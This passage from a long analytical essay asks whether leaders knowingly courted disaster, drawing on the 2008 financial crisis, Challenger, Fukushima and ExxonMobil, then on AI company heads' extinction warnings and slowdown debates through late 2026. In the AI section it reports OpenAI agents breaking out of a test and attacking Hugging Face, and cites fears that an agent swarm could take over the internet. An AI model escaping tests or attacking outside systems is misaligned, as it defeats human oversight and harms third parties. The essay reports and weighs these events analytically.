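The scientists who approved the Brookhaven collider made this mistake. They reasoned that dangerous collisions would already have occurred naturally in space and destroyed planets and stars, and they took the Earth's survival as part of the evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, but by then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of a flawed argument. The bias is only partial for nuclear crises, because a war in 1962 would probably have left survivors in the southern hemisphere, and their historians would have judged Kennedy much more harshly.

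## Whether companies that courted disaster knew the risk

After most man-made disasters, investigators find that somebody inside the organisation had seen the danger. The people in charge may still not have taken the risk knowingly, because the warning may never have reached them, or they may have read it and thought it was wrong. This matters for prevention because the threat of fines or lost pay can restrain managers who know they are taking a risk, but does little to restrain those who don't think they are.

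The 2008 financial crisis is the best case for testing whether decision-makers knew the risk or failed to see it, because there are records of what bankers did with their own money. A trader whose employer rewards them for ignoring an approaching crash still has strong reason to protect their own savings from it.

### Mortgage traders and their own houses

Cheng and colleagues compared 400 managers in mortgage securitisation, the business of bundling mortgages and selling investors a share of the repayments, with 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers. They found that the managers bought more housing during the boom than the analysts and lawyers did. If the managers had seen the crash coming, they might have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, and should have spent less on a house relative to their income, knowing that their bonuses would dry up.

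They did neither. In 2005, near the top of the market, the three groups behaved like this:

| Per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold without a replacement | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Second homes bought, or moves to a dearer home | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The differences in sales could easily be chance. The evidence for a difference in purchases between managers and analysts is much stronger, and that difference remained after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for whether people already owned several homes. It was also larger in Southern California than in New York, although prices in California had risen more and had further to fall. The Californian comparison included only 52 people.

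The managers may have bought houses because they were getting richer, but they also seem to have expected their incomes to last. Among those who bought, the average income on mortgage applications was 37% higher in the boom than in the years before it. The average manager's house cost 3.4 times their income in the boom, up from 3.2 times before, whereas someone who expected the good years to end would have spent cautiously. The managers then sold many of these houses between 2007 and 2009, which suggests that they had not expected their incomes to fall.

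Managers on the selling side of the mortgage securities market did worse with their own homes than managers on the buying side. Measured against simply keeping the homes they owned in 2000, the sellers' returns were about six percentage points lower than the buyers'. This counts against a popular account of the crisis, that the banks selling the securities knew they were bad while the investors buying them did not. If that were true, the sellers should have looked after their own property better than the buyers did.

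This evidence favours the view that managers misjudged the danger. But Cheng and colleagues tested whether managers foresaw a general fall in house prices, not whether they knew that particular loans were bad. In emails later released in lawsuits, people at about this level called some of their own products garbage. A trader could believe that and still expect the housing market as a whole to hold up.

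Bad incentives may still have caused managers' ignorance of the risk. Someone whose bonus depends on rising prices has little reason to look for signs of a fall. The house purchases are good evidence that managers didn't know about the risk, but don't show why they didn't.

### Bank chiefs who lost money too

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied the chief executives of 95 American banks, who, unlike mid-level managers, set their banks' strategies. If chief executives had gambled because they had little of their own money at risk, banks whose chief executives had more at risk should have come through the crisis better.

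Banks whose chief executives had larger stakes in them did worse in the financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each chief executive's stake by how many dollars the executive would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. A stake about 4.7 times as large was associated with a shareholder return 9.6 percentage points lower. Large cash bonuses and share options, which many people blamed for the crisis, had no clear connection with how badly a bank did.

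More than three-quarters of the chief executives also reported selling no shares in 2007 or 2008, and the average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares alone. The median loss was $5.1 million; a few executives with enormous holdings raised the average. The law required chief executives to report any transactions that would have protected them against a fall in the share price, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched for these and found none. They conclude that the chief executives took risks they thought would benefit shareholders.

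This is strong evidence against the idea that chief executives knowingly sacrificed their shareholders, but weaker evidence that incentives were harmless. A chief executive with a large stake has the same incentives as other shareholders, and limited liability already encourages shareholders to take more risk than is good for everyone else. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also acknowledge that chief executives may have feared losing their jobs if their companies didn't keep growing as fast as competitors.

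### What the executives had already taken out

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, object that losses at the end of the story leave out what executives earned along the way. Their examples are Bear Stearns, which sold itself to JPMorgan in an emergency deal in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt that September. The chief executive of each bank lost more than $900 million on paper from the peak in early 2007. But both had been collecting bonuses and selling shares for years:

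| Millions of 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns chief | Bear Stearns top five | Lehman chief | Lehman top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 88 | 327 | 62 | 164 |
| Proceeds from selling shares, 2000–2008 | 289 | 1,106 | 461 | 850 |
| Holdings left after the collapse | 12 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Less: value of holdings in 2000 | 360 | 798 | 301 | 601 |
| Net gain | 28 | 664 | 222 | 413 |

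*Rounded, so columns may not add up exactly*

The banks did not take back any of the bonuses, although the record profits that had justified them largely disappeared. Long-term shareholders lost most of their money, while the executives made money overall. Their gains varied, and the chief of Bear Stearns made only 8% in nine years on a holding worth $360 million. He kept about twice as many shares as he sold.

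Gambling made financial sense for the executives if the extra risk improved their prospects when they took it. A positive total doesn't prove that it did, since they would have made far more if their banks had survived. For example, a risky strategy might let an executive take out an extra $40 million a year, but carry a 10% chance each year of wiping out $200 million in shares that they can't yet sell. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so the executive gains on average by taking the risk. If the bank then collapses, the executive will still hold the shares, and so will appear not to have foreseen the collapse.

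Both banks made executives wait about five years before selling most of the shares they received as pay. But an executive who expected the collapse would have sold every share as soon as the rules allowed, and the banks' executives kept many shares they were free to sell. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that these executives therefore didn't expect the collapse. They claim only that the pay rewarded excessive risk and that nobody should rule out that it had an effect. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) use the term "managerial incentives hypothesis" for the stronger claim that pay led banks to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders.

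### Did they sell early?

The dispute has since moved to when executives sold their shares. In *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, Peydró, Akin and Marin (2016) studied 170 American banks over an earlier period, from January 2005 to March 2006, just before house prices peaked. Banks whose top five executives increased their selling more did worse in the crisis. An increase of one standard deviation in selling predicted a return 7.3 percentage points lower, or 13.3 points lower at banks heavily exposed to property.

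Sales by independent directors and less senior officers predicted nothing, as one would expect if only the top executives understood the danger. Yet the banks whose executives had sold most didn't cut their borrowing, property lending or dividends. Peydró and colleagues read this as support for the incentive explanation, because executives seem to have protected themselves but not their banks.

Executives sell shares for many reasons, and the amounts were modest. At the median bank, the top five executives together sold 0.12% of the company in 15 months. Sales in the year before the crisis also predicted nothing, and Peydró and colleagues suggest this is because insiders who foresee a crash sell early and then stop, for fear of prosecution. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since both selling shares and keeping them can then count as evidence of foresight.

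Cziraki (2018), in *Trading by bank insiders before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, found that before 2006, insiders at banks with a lot of property lending traded much like insiders elsewhere. From the middle of 2006, when house prices first fell, they were 20% more likely to sell. This suggests they learned of the danger when prices turned. Peydró and colleagues attribute their disagreement with an earlier version of Cziraki's paper to differences in the banks, the executives and the statistical methods.

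The two explanations may each be right about a different period. Bankers could have built up the risk without recognizing it and then, once prices fell, carried on at work while selling some of their own shares. This would fit Cziraki's results and most of the others, but nobody has tested it directly. The dispute also continues because the two sides are defending different claims, which can both be true. Fahlenbrach and Stulz argue that executives didn't knowingly betray shareholders, while Bebchuk and colleagues argue that pay gave executives a reason to take too much risk.

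### Two estimates of the same rocket

In other disasters, the risk estimates themselves survive. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned about the cold in the hours before the launch.

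The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the high figures and managers the low ones. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

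The engineers didn't all agree, however. Feynman collected these estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a failure:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The Marshall engineers reported to NASA's managers, whose estimate of the risk was more than 300 times lower. The manufacturer's engineers were also far more optimistic than Marshall's, which suggests that technical training alone doesn't stop people from being too optimistic about their own product.

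The managers' figure didn't come from experience. About 1 in 24 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or should be.

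The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss before *Challenger*'s last flight were little help in judging the risk. The chance of such a run was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it was the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The successes therefore favoured the managers' figure by less than 1.3 to one. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the odds against losing that many would have been about a million to one.

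The damage on earlier flights was much more informative, but officials misread it. Hot gas had repeatedly eroded the O-rings, in one case by a third of their radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor" of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode. A bridge has no safety factor if its normal load cracks a beam a third of the way through, because something is happening that its designers didn't understand.

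Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep the agency funded, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

### How damage came to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident with the first explanation in mind. She told Hond that the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". Her *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* sets out the theory behind that phrase, which holds that managers under competitive pressure break the law whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty.

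Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reprints a passage in which Vaughan describes finding in the records that the apparent violations were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". For example, the commission had treated NASA's waivers as reckless, but issuing a waiver was a formal procedure. Vaughan concluded that nobody had knowingly gambled with lives.

Vaughan's alternative is the "normalization of deviance". When a booster first came back with a damaged seal, engineers and managers studied the damage, decided the seal still had enough safety margin, and approved the next flight. After that, similar damage no longer surprised them, and slightly worse damage seemed only slightly unusual. Each decision was reasonable by the standard of the previous one, and successful flights seemed to confirm their judgment.

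The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight. NASA's managers pointed out that seals had also been damaged on a warm day, so the evidence seemed mixed. But the engineers had presented only flights with damage. The commission that investigated the accident later looked at all 24 earlier flights and found damage on all four of the coldest and on only three of the other 20. Both sides had the data on these flights, which would have settled the argument, but neither had put it together.

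Vaughan argues convincingly against conscious wrongdoing, but incentives could still have influenced the decisions. Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection to launching after a private discussion in which one told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". The standards Feynman examined also kept changing in ways that allowed more flights. NASA let engine turbine blades run for 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had already found a crack, and defended this by counting only a complete fracture as a failure. If people had merely been bad at judging cracks, some of the changes would probably have made the rules stricter.

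The commission also found that the officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the engineers' objections. Telling them could have prevented the disaster even if the pressure to fly had stayed the same.

### A wave of 15.7 metres

The risk estimate did reach senior executives at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast. In 2002, a government earthquake research body said that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench offshore. It put the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any one stretch. In March 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that the tsunami from such an earthquake could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. The reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, and TEPCO had planned for a wave of less than 6 metres.

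Staff took the 15.7-metre result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, in June 2008. They thought a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. At the end of July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method first, and TEPCO built no defences in the meantime. The following February, at a meeting with the company's chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, a manager mentioned that some people expected a wave of about 14 metres. TEPCO gave its regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out its power, and three reactors melted down.

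Japanese courts have disagreed about what the executives should have done:

- Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel forced a criminal trial of Katsumata, Muto and the former vice-president Ichiro Takekuro over the deaths of 44 people, mostly hospital patients who died after a chaotic evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the High Court agreed in 2023.
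- In a separate case brought by shareholders, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives in July 2022 to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, then nearly $100 billion. It found the 2002 forecast credible and thought that TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight in time.
- In March 2025, the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final. Katsumata had died the previous year.
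- In June 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the ¥13.3 trillion award, ruling that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami.

The courts disagreed mainly about how far to trust the 2002 forecast. The criminal courts thought it too uncertain to oblige executives to shut the plant down. That is a reasonable test for sending someone to prison, but a forecast too weak to support a conviction can still be good reason to build a wall.

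If the 6% figure was accurate and asking for another study delayed protection by three years, the chance of the tsunami arriving in that time was about 0.6%. With damage of ¥13.3 trillion, the expected cost of the delay was roughly ¥80 billion. If the wall cost ¥50 billion and TEPCO could borrow at 3%, putting off the spending saved it less than ¥5 billion. Even if the true risk was only a tenth of the forecast, the expected cost of the delay was greater than the savings.

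This calculation assumes that the defences would have worked, which is uncertain. In a 2022 case about the government's liability, the Supreme Court reasoned that a wall based on the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. But watertight doors and generators on higher ground would have helped against many kinds of flood. Another company had strengthened the flood defences at its Tokai plant, further down the coast, and that plant kept enough power to cool its reactor.

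Muto's decision fits both explanations. Construction would have been an immediate, visible expense, and might have led local people to ask why the plant was still running. The study cost little and had a respectable scientific purpose. But a manager who honestly doubted the forecast might have done the same, and a 0.6% risk over three years is small enough to feel like no risk at all.

### ExxonMobil's forecasts

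ExxonMobil had little reason to doubt its scientists' methods. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected the forecasts that scientists at the oil company and its predecessor Exxon made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts matched the warming that followed, depending on the method of comparison. They predicted an average of 0.2°C of warming per decade and were about as accurate as forecasts by academics and governments.

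In 1977, a senior Exxon scientist, James Black, told the company's management committee that the most likely way people were changing the climate was by releasing carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Yet in 1999, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, publicly dismissed climate projections as based on unproven models or speculation.

ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public, and its scientists published much of their research in academic journals, so that work was not secret. An accurate forecast in a company's files also doesn't prove that its chief executive believed it. In the early 1980s, it was still uncertain how much warming to expect, but that doesn't explain why the company's public statements so consistently emphasized doubt, since the warming could also have turned out worse than forecast.

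ExxonMobil's conduct is therefore good evidence for the incentive explanation, but weak evidence about how people judge rare disasters, because its scientists were forecasting gradual warming as the most likely outcome. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, many of them not yet born, while its shareholders would immediately bear the cost of using less oil.

### Who knew, and who would have paid

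| Case | Who held the estimate | Whether it reached the top | Who stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities | Few people expected a national crash, though some knew that particular loans were bad | Disputed before mid-2006 | Shareholders, executives and taxpayers |
| *Challenger* | Engineers | Not the final warning about the cold | The crew, and NASA's reputation |
| Fukushima | TEPCO's own staff and a subsidiary | Yes, from 2008 | Residents, taxpayers and TEPCO |
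| ExxonMobil | Company scientists | Yes, from 1977 | Mostly people outside the company |

Better communication would have helped most at NASA, where the final warning never reached the people who could have acted on it. It would have changed little at ExxonMobil, where scientists had already told executives what they knew. A carbon tax would have given those executives a stronger reason to act. TEPCO's executives had the tsunami estimate but could treat it as provisional. A rule requiring temporary protection while experts debated the estimate would have removed the advantage of asking for another study.

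The banks are harder to fix because their chiefs already had a great deal to lose, and those with the most to lose did worst. The threat of losing bonuses after a collapse would have done little to restrain a chief who did not expect one. Bebchuk and colleagues still recommend taking bonuses back, because even if misplaced optimism caused the last crisis, the same pay arrangements could tempt executives who see the next one more clearly to take the risk anyway.

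## What the heads of AI companies say about extinction and what they do

TEPCO's executives had an estimate of the tsunami for years and said nothing about it in public. By contrast, the heads of the leading AI companies have said repeatedly that the technology they sell might kill everybody, and they have kept building it. They clearly know about the warning, but it is unclear whether they mean it and, if they do, why they continue.

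### What they have said

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed it too.

Only some of these leaders have been willing to give a probability. Amodei gave his latest figure to a news outlet in 2025, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave his at a conference. Hassabis answered a question on Lex Fridman's podcast, and Altman spoke to investors. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered written questions on LessWrong. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, spoke to Bloomberg, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI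 scientist, spoke to the BBC.

| Leader | Year | Estimate, or the nearest thing to one |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | About 10% or 20% that AI ends humanity |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" that extinction follows within a year of human-level AI |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025 | No figure, but "definitely non-zero" |
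| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2023 | No figure; the bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | 2025 | No figure; Microsoft would drop a system that might "run away from us" |
| Yann LeCun, Meta | 2023 | The fear is "preposterously ridiculous" |

These answers are not comparable enough to rank the leaders, because Amodei's figure includes outcomes short of extinction and Legg's covers a single year. Axios also notes that inside a lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something nobody has done before, although passengers would refuse to fly if an aircraft maker's head of safety gave the same figure.

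Meta is less of an exception than it was. In 2017 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible", but in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". LeCun has since left, and Meta's AI chief is now Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

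### Why they carry on

The oldest reason these executives give for building AI is that somebody else will build it if they don't. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It is a clear example of the incentive explanation, since Altman argued only that abstaining would achieve nothing, not that AI was worth the risk. But the argument did not account for how another competitor would affect the other developers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023, so Google had three new rivals, including OpenAI.

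A related reason for building AI is that it is better to build it oneself than to leave it to others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that a careful company makes others more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such calls, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

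The theory is plausible for practices that recruits can see and competitors can copy without giving up much, but much less plausible for going slowly, which would require a much bigger sacrifice. Amodei also concedes that it works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. So a company that wants to be a good influence has a reason to race.

"Better us than them" fits the incentive explanation, but it also requires each leader to be right that they are safer than their rivals, and they can't all be right. In 2017, according to another email from Musk's lawsuit, Musk feared that Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship, and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever replied that a company under Musk's control might let Musk do the same. Given how overconfident Friedman's officials were about matters they had no stake in, one should probably discount anybody's claim to be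 the trustworthy one.

The third reason is the size of the benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Musk said in 2024 that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one, and Altman calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei emphasizes medicine rather than wealth, as someone with his estimates would have to under Jones's models to justify taking the risk.

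Large benefits are a better argument for building AI than for building it quickly. About 170,000 people die each day, so at most 7 million or so would die during a six-week delay, even if AI would have prevented every death. Extinction would kill 8 billion. On these figures, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.09 percentage points. Anyone who puts the danger at 10% or more, and thinks careful work can reduce it, should readily accept the delay.

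Amodei argues that the risk is manageable. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because he thinks the danger depends on how people build it. With the right choices, he writes, "we can make [the risks] very small". The managers March and Shapira studied took a similar view of risk.

Amodei is right that the odds aren't fixed, but an estimate of the risk should already account for the choices people are likely to make. Suppose good choices would bring the risk down to 2% and bad ones would leave it at 50%. Someone who puts the overall risk at 25% must then think there is nearly an even chance that people will choose badly. Amodei may have lowered his estimate since 2025. If he hasn't, he still puts the risk at 25%, and "we can make them very small" describes only what is possible.

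Whether this reason is sound judgement or misjudgement depends on whether anyone knows how to control such a system. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In a September 2026 post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". NASA's engineers were also gloomier than its managers, but Hubinger gave his view publicly, so his chief executive almost certainly knows about it.

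Finally, some leaders, such as LeCun, have thought that the risk isn't real. They aren't knowingly gambling with extinction, though they may be misjudging the danger. Leaders who doubt the danger can still feel pressure to hurry. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars on AI would be very unfortunate, but that the risk was "higher on the other side", meaning the risk of building superintelligence too late.

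Hardly any heads of AI companies mention money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did so in a private diary entry from 2017, which also became public through Musk's lawsuit. He asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. The entry shows that he was thinking about wealth, but not that it determined his decisions. Musk has offered a less calculated motive. At the launch of a new model in July 2025, he said AI would probably be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it.

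### September to December 2026

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had responded by pausing some of its training and moving resources to safety. The company still released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Three days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

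On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had told a staff meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had changed his mind about the speed of AI development because AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm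 of agents would try to do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
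- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed the call for a slowdown. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) describes it as gaining traction within two days. But Altman, who favoured safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, said that pacing did not mean stopping, according to *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala). *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh) notes that the limits on speed in Amodei's plan depended on the whole industry, so Anthropic would not have to adopt them alone.

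On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had already written that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult and had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption.

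The suit raises a real difficulty. Customers lose something when suppliers agree to hold back a better product, and antitrust law exists to prevent that. But companies in a trust dilemma need such an agreement, and if the law makes them afraid even to discuss one, each has to guess what the others will do.

Meanwhile, Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 about a week later. On 19 November Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

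In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and let the government hold back development when the danger was too great. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

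Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Companies would raise these limits as their safeguards improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Faisal (2026) quotes the full line in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

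On 22 November, Pachocki had suggested basing such a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after pretraining, the long first stage of its training. OpenAI tests this on private computer code that the model has never seen, and reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. If the logarithm is natural, that is equivalent to choosing between 2.7 equally likely fragments. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss fell to about 0.76, or 2.1 fragments.

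Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each company measures itself on its own code, so their scores can't be compared. He also pointed out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from later training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. If companies capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into that later stage, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

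Kaplan seems to have the stronger argument. A limit that companies can meet while building ever stronger models would reassure people without restraining the companies. Still, within three months the largest AI companies had gone from answering a resignation letter to arguing about which number to cap.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Sceptics have long suspected that talk of extinction is a way to sell AI, because a product that might end the world sounds impressive. The timing of the warnings has encouraged this suspicion. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic raised the idea of an industry-wide pause in June 2026 while it was preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". When Hubinger posted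 his estimate in September, some people took it for fear marketing just before the share sale.

Others suspect a different commercial motive, which is to shut out competitors. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company about as much as a large one, so they burden small companies more. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends the rules in its own favour. This objection is stronger against compulsory audits than against OpenAI's ceiling on capability, which would hurt the leading companies most because others could catch up while the leaders were held back.

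The best reply to the marketing theory is that the warnings began years before the companies had chatbots to sell. Legg gave his estimate in 2011. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei was working on the risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

However, these statements may have helped to attract money and talent. Altman wrote his 2015 email to a billionaire who already feared AI and soon became one of OpenAI's main backers, so Altman had reason to please him even in a private message.

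People with no product to promote give similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Coxon insisted that his warning was not a "marketing stunt", and promotion is an unlikely motive for someone who resigned and accused his former employer of recklessness. He also wrote that many executives sounded more worried in private than in public. If their warnings were marketing, they would be expected to sound more worried in public.

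The warnings have also been bad for business. Within a day or so of Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A company that only wanted to sound impressive could have promoted its models' mathematical ability instead.

Together, this evidence makes it unlikely that the leaders invented their fears, but sincere warnings can also benefit their companies. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices, and this reputation may also attract customers. It is therefore more useful to ask what the companies have given up, and whether they could expect to get it back, than to ask whether their leaders are sincere.

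### What they have given up

Anthropic has the longest list of measures. It delayed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and later began moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. It also won't use any model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it.

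Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead. He announced the delay eleven days after the share sale, too late to raise the price of the offering. The September essay, by contrast, came in time to influence buyers.

Anthropic also benefits, though. The company said it would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are Anthropic's most valuable asset, so it would have a reason to protect them from theft even if AI were harmless.

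Amodei wrote in September that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well. Six weeks is about a ninth of one year. He also wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, which is four to six times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait.

The difference between how much he slows down alone and how much he would slow down if everyone had to is a rough measure of how much competition matters. This fits the incentive explanation well, because a leader who thought the present speed was worth the risk wouldn't ask for a law to slow everyone down, and one who had overlooked the danger wouldn't be delaying. A leader who mainly wanted to hold rivals back might also ask for such a law, but would have no reason to invite inspectors in first. Anthropic has begun working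 with embedded evaluators, which is some evidence that it is in a trust dilemma and would slow down further if others did.

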